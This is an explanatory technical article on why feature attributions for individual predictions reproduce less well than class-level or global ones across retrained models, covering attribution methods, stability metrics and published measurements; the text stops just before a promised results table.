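# Why feature attributions for individual predictions reproduce less well than class-level ones, and the part played by the decision boundary

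## Local, class-level and global attributions, and what changes when a model is retrained

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a model's output. Developers use attributions to explain single predictions, and average them to describe how a model treats a whole class or dataset. Retraining the model often changes the attributions for single predictions more than it changes the averages.

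Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications and declines one applicant because the predicted risk of default is above the cutoff. An attribution method ranks the features behind the score, and the lender cites the top one, too many open credit lines, in its letter to the applicant. The lender then retrains the model on the same records with a different random seed. Accuracy on held-out applications stays the same, and the list of features that matter most across all applicants barely changes. This applicant's score also barely changes, and the lender would still decline the loan, but the top reason is now a short credit history.

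The case is invented, but US law does require creditors to explain denials. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a creditor that denies credit must state the "principal reasons", and these must relate to factors that the scoring system actually used (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). Each of the two letters can correctly describe the model behind it. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) describes a worse hypothetical case, in which an applicant is told that existing credit lines hurt the application and then learns that they would have helped under a trivially different model.

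The overall list of top features can also change when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model in which the top feature for the whole dataset switches between annual income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated, depending on the seed. The pattern in the lender's case is common but not guaranteed.

### Classifiers, logits and boundaries

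A classifier is a function that assigns an input to a class. Here the input is a row of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ describing an applicant. Most classifiers compute a score first. With two classes, the usual score is the logit, the logarithm of the odds: $f(x) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the class of interest. A probability of 0.5 gives a logit of 0, and a probability of 0.8 gives about 1.39. With more than two classes, a neural network produces one raw score per class before converting them to probabilities, and these scores are also called logits.

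The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is a vector whose entries each give the rate at which the logit rises as one feature rises and the others stay fixed. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. This is where $f(x) = 0$ for a classifier that picks the likelier of two classes, and where $f(x) = c$ for a lender with a cutoff $c$. At a point on the boundary, a nonzero gradient is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary, so if the boundary tilts between two models, the gradient changes direction too.

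Training searches for parameters that minimise a loss, the average error on the training data. Regularisation adds a penalty on large or complex parameters, so that training minimises loss $+\ \lambda \times$ penalty, where $\lambda$ is the regularisation strength. A common penalty is the sum of the squared parameters.

### Four ways to compute a local attribution

A local attribution is the vector of feature scores that explains one model's output on one input. The simplest is the input gradient. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter et al., 2009) uses the gradient of the predicted probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the gradient of the raw class score, on the grounds that close to the input the network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the entries of the gradient. For two classes,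 the choice affects only the length of the vector, because the gradient of the probability equals $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit. The probability gradient therefore shrinks towards zero when the model is confident.

A gradient can also vanish where the function is flat, even if the feature did all the work. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays level after that. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, for instance), walks in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

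$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in the output. In general, the scores sum to this change, $f(x) - f(x')$.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine revealing the features of $x$ one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is the average change in the output at the moment when $j$ appears:

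$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is the set already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the rest take values from a background dataset. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. For a linear model with weights $w_j$ and independent features, the sum reduces to $w_j(x_j - \mathrm{E}(x_j))$, the weight times the feature's distance from its average. In general, the sum for each feature covers $2^{d-1}$ subsets, more than half a million for 20 features, so most software estimates the values from random samples. But for tree-based models, the TreeExplainer algorithm from *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) computes them exactly.

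*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a classifier's prediction on a single input. LIME makes many random variants of the input by deleting parts of it, such as words from a text, and records the classifier's output on each. It then fits a linear model with a limited number of features to those outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original. Its coefficients are the attribution.

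These methods can give different answers for the same model and input. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zeros, Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients assign all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it evenly. The choice of reference can also change the answer, even when the model and the record stay the same. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who uses 53 percent of the available revolving credit. Delinquency contributes most to the gap in score when the reference is a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, but revolving credit use contributes most when the reference is passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories. Measuring how retraining changes an explanation therefore requires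 holding the method, the explained output and the reference fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) adds the treatment of missing features to that list, because when features are correlated, Shapley values depend on whether the missing ones are filled in independently of the known ones or consistently with them.

### Class-level and global attributions

Write $a_j(x)$ for the local attribution of feature $j$ at input $x$. The class-level attribution is the signed average over the $n_c$ inputs of class $c$, and the global attribution is the average size over all $n$ inputs in the dataset:

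$$C_j = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{x \in c} a_j(x), \qquad G_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} |a_j(x)|$$

The two can rank features in opposite orders. Suppose that a small dataset holds three applicants, all of whom later defaulted, and that the attributions to the logit of default are these:

| | Age of credit file | Recent credit inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Applicant B | −2.0 | +0.5 |
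| Applicant C | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Class-level (signed mean) | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Global (mean absolute value) | 1.43 | 0.6 |

File age has the largest global attribution but almost no class-level attribution, because A and B cancel. This can also happen with real classes. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to separate one species of iris from a class that combined two others. Flowers of one of those two species fell into the combined class because their petals were smaller than those of the target species, and flowers of the other because their petals were larger. In a signed average over that class, the attributions to petal size would largely cancel, even though it was the feature that mattered most.

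Averaging absolute values keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling, but it loses their direction. It also understates the importance of features that matter a great deal to only a few people. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) found in *Summarize with Caution* that all ten developers they interviewed relied on the mean absolute value somewhere in their work, and some complained that it fails to account for rare features with a large influence.

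Signed class averages are less standard. In credit scoring, Sudjianto and Burakov calculate something similar by averaging the evidence that a characteristic gives about default over defaulters and subtracting the average over non-defaulters. This difference describes the information in a credit record, and they distinguish it from the reasons for a particular score. The class also needs to be defined carefully when comparing models, because grouping inputs by predicted label can move those near the decision boundary into or out of the class from one model to the next. Grouping by recorded label keeps the same inputs in every average.

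### What differs between training runs

A training run is one complete fit of a model, with its own random seed, data sample and settings. Several things can differ between two runs:

- A neural network starts from random initial weights, and a different start usually leads to a different end point.
- Training feeds the data through in small batches in random order, and each batch shifts the parameters before the next one arrives.
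- Dropout, a form of regularisation, switches off a random part of the network at each training step.
- The data sample may change, because new records come in or because the developer splits the old ones differently. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, often draw a random subset of rows and features for each tree.
- Developers may change the hyperparameters, the settings that they fix before training, such as the learning rate, the depth of a tree or the regularisation strength.

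Brunet and colleagues use "underspecification" for cases where the training recipe (the data, model class and hyperparameters) is fixed but does not fully determine the model, so changing the seed can produce a different one. When developers also compare different recipes and find several that perform equally well, they call it the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman introduced. Models can differ much more in the second case, so a figure for how well explanations reproduce means little without a list of what varied.

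### Why many models can be equally accurate

Two models are equally accurate if their performance differs by less than a stated tolerance. A Rashomon set contains every model within that tolerance of the best one. Such sets can be large, partly because accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary each test input falls. Doubling every logit of a two-class model with its boundary at zero doubles every gradient without changing any decision. Away from the data, a flexible model can bend in many ways without losing accuracy. A local attribution depends on the shape of the function around one input, which a performance score averaged over thousands of inputs does little to constrain.

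Correlated features add a more specific reason, as a linear example shows. Suppose an outcome equals $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise with variance 1, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. The best model has weights $(1, 1)$. Moving an amount $t$ from the second weight to the first raises the mean squared error by $2t^2(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, the weights become $(1.5, 0.5)$ and the error rises from 1 to 1.025, a difference that would be hard to detect with a modest test set. With uncorrelated features, the same shift would raise the error to 1.5.

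For an applicant with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1.2$, the linear SHAP formula gives attributions of 1.0 and 1.2 under the best model, so $x_2$ is the main reason for the score. Under the other model the attributions are 1.5 and 0.6, so $x_1$ is the main reason. The score itself only falls from 2.2 to 2.1. Caraker and colleagues show that, in general, the permitted shift for a fixed tolerance grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Brunet and colleagues find that stronger correlation also widens the range of weights within the tolerance in ridge regression, a linear model with a squared penalty. A weight near zero can change sign within that range, which reverses the direction of the feature's attribution.

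This example is a simplified version of the income and debt-to-income case. The global attributions shift too, from equal to a 3:1 ratio, because the change in weights affects every applicant in the same proportion.

### Reproducibility, explainer noise and input sensitivity

Reproducibility is how closely attributions agree between training runs that should be interchangeable. Agreement can be measured on the scores, their signs or the top-ranked features. Two other kinds of instability look much like poor reproducibility.

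Explainer noise is variation that comes from an explanation method's own random sampling while the model stays fixed. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) lists it among the drawbacks of methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The variation can be severe, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows with the example of Alice, an applicant who was denied. One SHAP run attributes the denial to credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run on the same model and record ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

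Hwang and colleagues use separate seeds for training and for the explainer, and vary them independently to distinguish the variation each causes. The separation is imperfect because the explainer seed does not control every random choice in the SHAP software. Brunet and colleagues instead reuse the same random samples for every model, so two models with identical outputs everywhere would receive identical explanations. Input gradients, and exact Shapley values for trees on a fixed background, have no explainer randomness to separate out.

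Input sensitivity is how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly, again with the model fixed. Much of the literature on "robust" explanations is about this property, but low input sensitivity neither implies reproducibility nor follows from it. Each of the linear models above has the same gradient at every input, so its gradient explanations do not change with the input, but the gradient changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.5, 0.5)$ when one model replaces the other. Conversely, the explanation from a single decision tree grown without randomness can change abruptly when an applicant's income crosses a split, but refitting the tree to the same data gives the same explanation every time.

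## How to measure whether an explanation reproduces

To measure reproducibility, one takes several models that should be interchangeable, explains their predictions on the same inputs, and scores how well the explanations agree. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, 2025) does this for text classifiers, where the features are words. The same procedure works for tables and images with few changes.

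### The procedure

1. Decide what may vary between runs, such as the seed alone or the seed and the data sample, and fix everything else, including the inputs to explain. Caraker and colleagues show how much can slip in otherwise. When each seed also drew its own split into training and test data, 162 of 435 feature pairs in a breast cancer dataset changed order in more than a tenth of runs. With one fixed split, 102 did.

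2. Train several models. Bogaert and colleagues trained 200 copies of a French language model that differed only in the seed.

3. Keep the models that are equally accurate. Bogaert and colleagues kept the 100 most accurate, having checked that the best and worst of these did not differ significantly. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, instead accept image classifiers whose accuracies lie within ±3 percent. A fixed tolerance is easier to interpret, because on a small test set even a large gap in accuracy can be statistically insignificant.

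4. Keep the inputs on which all of these models predict the same label. If two models disagree about the label, their explanations ought to differ. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, argue for the same filter when the input changes instead of the model, since without it a score mixes fragile explanations with sensitive predictions. The filter mostly removes inputs near the decision boundary, and it removes more of them as the number of models grows. The share removed belongs in the results, because borderline applicants are often the ones with most reason to ask for an explanation.

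5. Explain every remaining input with every model, using the same method, output and reference.

6. Compare the explanations at the local and the class level with the same similarity measure.

For the last step, let $a^{(r)}(x)$ be the local attribution from model $r$ and $C^{(r)}$ the class-level attribution from that model. With $m$ models and $n_c$ inputs in the class, the two scores are

$$R_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{x \in c}\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{r<s}\mathrm{sim}\bigl(a^{(r)}(x), a^{(s)}(x)\bigr)$$

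$$R_{\text{class}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{r<s}\mathrm{sim}\bigl(C^{(r)}, C^{(s)}\bigr)$$

The local and class-level scores use the same models and inputs. The local score compares attributions and then averages the results, while the class-level score averages the attributions before comparing them. A gap between the scores therefore reflects when the averaging happens.

### Subtracting explainer noise

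If the explanation method draws random samples, the scores vary for two reasons. Repeating the explanation on one fixed model, with a new explainer seed each time, shows how much the method contributes. When the two sources are independent, their variances add:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{explainer}}$$

If a feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across models and 0.06 across repeated explanations of one model, the standard deviation due to training is $\sqrt{0.10^2 - 0.06^2} = 0.08$. This subtraction works for variances and squared distances, but not for rank correlations or top-$k$ overlaps. For those, one can report the scores across models and across repeated explanations side by side, or average several explanations of each model until the explainer noise is negligible, since averaging $K$ independent explanations divides the explainer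 variance by $K$.

Sampling error in the attributions can distort the comparison between local and class-level reproducibility. Averaging over a class reduces errors that are independent across inputs, so class-level attributions would look more reproducible than local ones even if every training run produced the same model. Averaging may not reduce errors from a background sample shared by all inputs.

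Caraker and colleagues ran the fixed-model check on a neural network's global attributions using Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any model by sampling subsets of features. Across 20 repeats, each with a fresh background of 50 records, 11 percent of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of the repeats. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87 percent did. Increasing the background to 200 records reduced the 11 percent to 4 percent, so in this case training accounts for nearly all of the instability.

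For individual predictions the noise can be much more serious. On fixed models, *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) reports tests that could not confirm the top-ranked feature on more than a quarter of inputs. Hwang and colleagues find that whether retraining the model or resampling the explainer causes more variation depends on the dataset. They use five training seeds and five explainer seeds, which gives ten pairs of explanations per input for each source. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, while resampling changed them more on two with about 45,000. They did not cross every training seed with every explainer seed, so they could not test whether some models are noisier to explain than others.

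Explanations reproduce better with a larger background sample. On Give Me Some Credit, one of the two large datasets, the three top-ranked features for a neural network differed in 49 percent of comparisons with 100 background records and in 19 percent with 1,600. Summarising the background by clustering also makes repeated explanations agree with each other, but they can then differ from the explanation computed with the full background. For a decision tree on the same data, the top three features differed clearly from the full-background explanation in 89 percent of explanations from a clustered background, compared with 6 percent from a random sample.

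### Small distances and different top features

Hwang and colleagues also show that the choice of measure can determine whether researchers notice the problem. They compared repeated explanations of a fixed model by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between their score vectors, and set a cutoff from randomly generated explanations. The share of comparisons beyond the cutoff rounded to zero on all four datasets. In the same comparisons, the top three features for a neural network differed in 24 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

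Part of that contrast comes from the cutoffs. The formula gives a distance cutoff of about 0.125 for ten features, which is lenient when the sizes of all the scores in an explanation add up to about 0.4. The cutoff for the top three features is so strict that replacing one of them exceeds it. But the finding holds without any cutoff, since the top feature differed in 43 percent of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit.

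If two features score 0.050 and 0.049, a change of 0.001 in each can swap their ranks while barely changing the attribution vector. Alice, the applicant whose two explanations shared no top feature, is an extreme case. Over five explainer runs, no feature was in her top three more than three times, whereas the median applicant in that dataset had three features that were in the top three at least four times.

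### Comparing two runs

Suppose that run A gives four features the scores (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) for one applicant, and run B gives (0.30, 0.45, 0.20, −0.05).

| Measure | Definition | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | Correlation between the two rankings of the features | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine of the angle between the two vectors | 0.89 |
| Sign agreement | Share of features with the same sign in both | 3 of 4 |
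| Top-1 overlap | Whether the top feature is the same | No |
| Top-2 overlap | Share of the top two features found in both | 2 of 2 |

This applicant would receive two different letters if the lender cited only the main reason, but would see the same two reasons both times if the lender cited two. The measure should therefore compare what the recipient will see.

Spearman correlation is $1 - 6\sum_j \delta_j^2 / (d(d^2-1))$, where $\delta_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s two ranks and $d$ is the number of features. Here the differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0 in size, which gives $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. A swap at the bottom of the ranking lowers the correlation as much as a swap at the top, so a comparison between models can reverse when only the top features are counted. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained each of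 six types of model 100 times and compared the global rankings of 47 features from the first 20 runs. Logistic regression reproduced best by Spearman correlation, at 0.92, against 0.76 to 0.79 for two kinds of tree ensemble, but the ensembles did best by overlap of the top five features. The ensembles had many near-zero features that changed rank between runs, which lowered their Spearman correlation without affecting the features anyone would report.

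Top-$k$ overlap avoids that problem, but it ignores order within the top $k$ and depends on where the list is cut. A near-tie between the third and fourth features can change the top three even if the first two stay the same. Studies measure overlap either as the fraction of the top $k$ that is shared or as the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. If two of three features match, the shared fraction is 0.67 and the Jaccard index is 0.5.

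Sign agreement matters because a change of sign turns a reason against an applicant into a reason in their favour. But it counts every feature equally. A and B differ in sign on a feature whose score is only 0.05 in size, and a dataset with many irrelevant features would produce such differences constantly. Counting only features that rank highly in at least one run makes the measure more informative.

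Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness. The largest scores dominate it, so a feature with a small score can change sign and barely affect the result. It also ignores the length of the vectors, which helps when one model just has larger logits than another, but not when the size of a contribution matters. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed reject cosine similarity as too coarse for the small but important changes they want to detect.

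### Measures that use many runs

We can add a third run, C, with scores (0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.05). Three runs are far too few to support a conclusion, but they are enough to show the arithmetic.

The flip rate is the share of runs that put two features in the opposite order from the majority. Feature 1 ranks above feature 2 in runs A and C but not in B, so the flip rate is one third. It cannot exceed one half. If the flip rate is $p$, the chance that two runs disagree is $2p(1-p)$, or 18 percent when $p$ is 10 percent. A flip between nearly tied features counts as much as a complete reversal.

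A feature's signal-to-noise ratio is the absolute value of its mean attribution across runs divided by the standard deviation of that attribution. Feature 1 has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so its ratio is 4. The ratio is also about 4 for feature 2, but 0.3 for feature 4. If attributions are normally distributed across runs, a feature with ratio $s$ gets an attribution with the opposite sign from its mean in a fraction $\Phi(-s)$ of runs, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That fraction is 16 percent at a ratio of 1 and 2.5 percent at 1.96.

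Two features can both have high ratios and still change order. The gap between features 1 and 2 averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.18, a ratio of 0.28. Applying the same normal formula to the gap gives a predicted flip rate of 39 percent. Caraker and colleagues checked this formula on 1,325 correlated feature pairs from six datasets, using global attributions. Its predictions closely matched the observed flip rates when the ratio was above 0.5. Below 0.5, it predicted a flip rate of 40 percent on average, but the observed rate was 18 percent.

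Bogaert and colleagues define signal-to-noise ratio differently, as the variance of the mean explanation across words divided by the average variance of a word's score across seeds. They find that this ratio can miss changes in the pattern of an explanation. Suppose two runs score three features (0, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 4) in one case, and (0, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 4) in another. Each feature has the same mean and spread in both cases, so neither kind of signal-to-noise ratio changes. But each run's correlation with the mean explanation is 1 in the first case and 0.65 in the second.

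They therefore prefer to correlate each run's explanation with a mean explanation. The mean has to leave out the run being compared, because including it makes the correlation too high. For run A, the correlation is 0.83 with the mean of B and C, but 0.93 if the mean includes A. Averaged over the three runs, the leave-one-out correlation is 0.85. This method also takes less computation, since 100 models need only 100 correlations, compared with 4,950 for pairwise comparison.

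This correlation does not change if a run adds the same amount to every score. It also does not identify which features vary, so Bogaert and colleagues add a box plot for each word. A low average correlation could also come from two groups of models whose explanations agree within each group but not between groups, in which case the mean explanation might describe neither group.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, compare whole distributions of scores. They run an explainer 50 times on one input with the model fixed, and estimate a smooth density for each feature's scores. For two features with densities $p$ and $q$, the separability is

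$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

The separation between two features is 0 when their densities coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold, so $k$ is the number of reasons it is safe to list. Conti and colleagues apply the measure only to explainer noise, but training runs could replace the 50 repeats. The measure treats each feature's distribution separately, so two features' densities could overlap a good deal even if the features rise and fall together with a constant gap and never swap places.

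### Measures based on classifiers and held-out data

The consistency score $C$ of Watson and colleagues rests on how easily a classifier can tell two models' explanations apart. They give a logistic regression the explanations that models $a$ and $b$ produce for many inputs, and train it to identify which model each explanation came from. If its accuracy is $M_{(a,b)}$, then averaging over the pairs of models gives

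$$C = 1 - \mathrm{mean}\bigl(2\,|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5|\bigr)$$

An accuracy of 50 percent, no better than guessing, gives $C = 1$, and perfect accuracy gives $C = 0$. $C$ measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is. A tiny but constant shift in one pixel could bring $C$ close to 0, even if every explanation looked the same to a reader. Logistic regression also relies mainly on differences in average scores, so two models with equal averages could explain each input differently and still get a $C$ near 1. $C$ alone is therefore a poor guide to local reproducibility.

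Fel and colleagues divide the data into five parts and train five models, each without one part. For an input in a given part, they compare the explanation from the model that never saw it with those from the other four. The distance is 1 minus the absolute value of the Spearman correlation. Mean generalisability, or MeGe, uses the cases where both models are right:

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{mean distance}}$$

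Because of the absolute value, an exactly reversed ranking counts as perfect agreement. MeGe also cannot fall below 0.5 with this distance, but the paper lists scores as low as 0.36, so the published values must use a different scaling.

Their second measure, relative consistency or ReCo, adds the cases where only one of the two models is right. It looks for the distance threshold $\gamma$ that best separates the two groups:

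$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_\gamma\,\bigl(\mathrm{TPR}(\gamma) + \mathrm{TNR}(\gamma) - 1\bigr)$$

Here TPR is the share of distances up to $\gamma$ that come from pairs where both models are right, and TNR is the share of distances above $\gamma$ that come from pairs where only one is right. A method that gives the same explanation whatever the model predicts would reproduce perfectly but have a low ReCo. The measure needs inputs on which models disagree, so it has to be computed before the filter in step 4. A high value shows that explanations agree more when both predictions are right than when only one is, but they may still not agree closely.

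### Baselines

The simplest baseline is the agreement that remains after randomly shuffling one explanation's scores among the features. With four features, a random ordering reaches a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 in 4 of 24 cases, so the score for runs A and B is unremarkable. With ten features, two random top-three lists share 0.9 features on average. Hwang and colleagues use a stricter baseline for rankings, in which the two rankings are noisy versions of a common order.

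Chance agreement also depends on the level of explanation. Global attributions are never negative, so their signs always agree. Their cosine similarity is also high by chance. Two unrelated vectors with many entries, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

Methods that multiply by the input need an additional control. Fel and colleagues warn that integrated gradients and gradient-times-input can score too well on MeGe, because the input is a factor in both explanations and can dominate them. Comparing two sets of random numbers, each multiplied by the same input, shows how much agreement the input produces by itself.

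A second baseline is how well explanations of different inputs agree within the same model. If they agree as well as explanations of one input do across models, the agreement across models provides little information about that input. A linear model is the extreme case, because its gradient is the same for every input.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, give a reason to expect this problem in practice. They trained models to detect whether a ten-word sentence contained the name John. Sentences without the name had no word that signalled their class, yet their explanations had a leave-one-out correlation of about 0.7 across 100 models. Loncour and colleagues observe that words near the beginning or end of the sentence, or near the replaced name, tended to receive more relevance. Comparing the explanations of different sentences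 within one model would show how much of the 0.7 comes from position.

### Common errors

The most common error is using too few runs. If two features have a true flip rate of 20 percent, five runs will show no flip about a third of the time, while 20 runs will miss it about 1 percent of the time. Ten pairwise comparisons from five models contain only five models' worth of information, and explaining thousands more inputs does not add models. The confidence interval that Bogaert and colleagues use for the average correlation therefore narrows with the square root of the number of models.

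*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) illustrates the risk with a different dataset-level importance measure, based on leaving features out. It compares rankings by Kendall correlation, which looks at the order of every pair of features. On one dataset, the correlation between the ranking from the single best tree and the ranking from at least 10,000 near-optimal trees was −0.22. With 100 trees, the correlation was 0.64.

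Preprocessing that differs between runs creates differences in attributions unrelated to what the models learned. If one run measures income in dollars and another in thousands of dollars, the gradient for income differs by a factor of 1,000 even when the models make identical predictions. Splitting a category such as occupation into one column per value also spreads its score over many columns. Hwang and colleagues keep one preprocessing step fixed and explain the original features, so occupation has one score in every run.

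A study that measures local and averaged attributions differently can find a gap in reproducibility where none exists. When Balfaqih and Arief compared the average global rankings of their six types of model, every Spearman correlation was at least 0.83, but the mean Jaccard index for the top five features of the same rankings was 0.44. A study that used top-five overlap for individual predictions and Spearman for global attributions could report a difference of that size even if both levels reproduced equally well.

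## How much explanations of individual predictions vary between training runs

Retraining leaves the explanation of a prediction almost unchanged for some tasks and models. For others, two equally accurate models' explanations of the same input are no more similar than one model's explanations of two different inputs. Most studies of this changed only the random seed between training runs. The studies used different similarity measures, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

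### Medical signals

The most detailed recent measurement used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained networks on about 871,000 ECGs to detect nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation. The input was one averaged heartbeat, recorded from eight leads. They trained a yes-or-no classifier for each diagnosis ten times, starting from different random weights, for a total of 90 networks. The networks were accurate. For every diagnosis, their mean chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one was above 95 percent. The researchers then explained 1,351 test ECGs with 12 attribution methods and calculated the Pearson correlation between the attribution maps that different networks produced for the same ECG.

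For most methods the mean correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, had the highest mean, 0.82 (standard deviation 0.12). Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a coarse map from an inner layer of the network by a finer gradient-based map, had the lowest, 0.29 (standard deviation 0.28). In the results section, Arends and colleagues give the range of 0.41 to 0.65 as if it covered every method, but their abstract limits it to "most methods", which is the only reading that fits the two extremes. The overall mean of 0.52 is harder to reconcile with the means for the nine diagnoses, which run from 0.54 to 0.62, unless they calculated the overall mean and the diagnosis means differently. Either way, the choice of method affected the correlation far more than the diagnosis did.

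Part of SmoothGrad's high score may come from the shape of the ECG or the architecture rather than from what the networks learned, and the same goes for plain gradients. When Arends and colleagues replaced the weights of one trained network with random ones, layer by layer, the maps from these two methods kept some correlation with the originals, while those from most other methods lost all of it. But SmoothGrad also did well in a test of whether the highlighted points matter. Replacing the 30 percent of data points that it ranked highest reduced the networks' performance to chance, while the same test with GradCAM, which uses the coarse map alone, barely lowered it.

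### Text

Loncour and colleagues fine-tuned 200 copies of a pretrained language model for each of their datasets and kept 100 equally accurate ones. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the words, and measured agreement by the leave-one-out correlation. The explanation method involves no random sampling, so all the variation comes from training.

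In the simplest task, the two classes of ten-word sentences differed only in whether they contained the name John or James. The explanations agreed almost perfectly and gave a high score only to the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence before training lowered the agreement slightly, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one of the texts compared.

When a random word replaced James, the correlation for sentences without John fell to the 0.7 noted earlier, although the models still classified every sentence correctly. Relevance propagation scores only the words present in a sentence, so it cannot attribute a prediction to a missing name. The same models can therefore give reproducible explanations for one class and much less reproducible ones for the other.

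Loncour and colleagues also compared two realistic tasks. Models sorted scientific abstracts into astrophysics and number theory with 99.8 percent accuracy, and French press articles into news and opinion with about 96 percent. Explanations reproduced better for the abstracts. They suggest that this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary. That is plausible, but the articles were also more than twice as long, in another language, and classified by a different pretrained model.

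All the copies for a task began from the same pretrained weights. The seed determined only the initial weights of the final classification layer, the order of the data and the dropout. Models trained from scratch could vary more.

### Tables

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP rankings from pairs of models that predicted the same label for an input. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.83 between two linear models, 0.72 between two tree ensembles and 0.55 between two neural networks. The correlation was below 0.5 in 7 percent of comparisons between linear models, 10 percent between tree ensembles and 34 percent between neural networks. The mean correlation between a neural network and a tree ensemble was 0.51, only slightly lower than between two neural networks.

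The linear and tree figures understate how well a single algorithm reproduces, because they include pairs of different algorithms, such as XGBoost (a boosted-tree program) and a random forest. Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost alone with different seeds on the same training data for 20 datasets, and the rankings correlated at exactly 1.000. Thackshanaramana concludes that training variance explains none of the disagreement between model classes. But the study used XGBoost's default settings, which give every tree all the rows and features, so changing the seed has no effect and the retrained models are identical. The test does not cover boosted trees that use random subsets of rows or features, which are common in practice.

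The neural network figure may include some explainer noise, because the study checked for it only on exact SHAP values for trees, which have none. Hwang and colleagues, who did vary the two seeds separately, also found that explanations often varied more for neural networks than for trees, though not on every dataset.

#### Input gradients on five datasets

By 2021, researchers knew that networks with similar accuracy can give different predictions for the same input. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) showed that the input gradients of such networks also differ, often more severely than their predictions. They also proved that two networks can assign identical labels and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere.

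For each tabular dataset, they trained 500 networks that differed only in the random seed, drew 24 of them at random and compared explanations across all 276 pairs. They repeated this with 500 networks that differed only in which one training record was left out. As a baseline, they compared explanations of different inputs within the same model. The table gives mean Spearman correlations.

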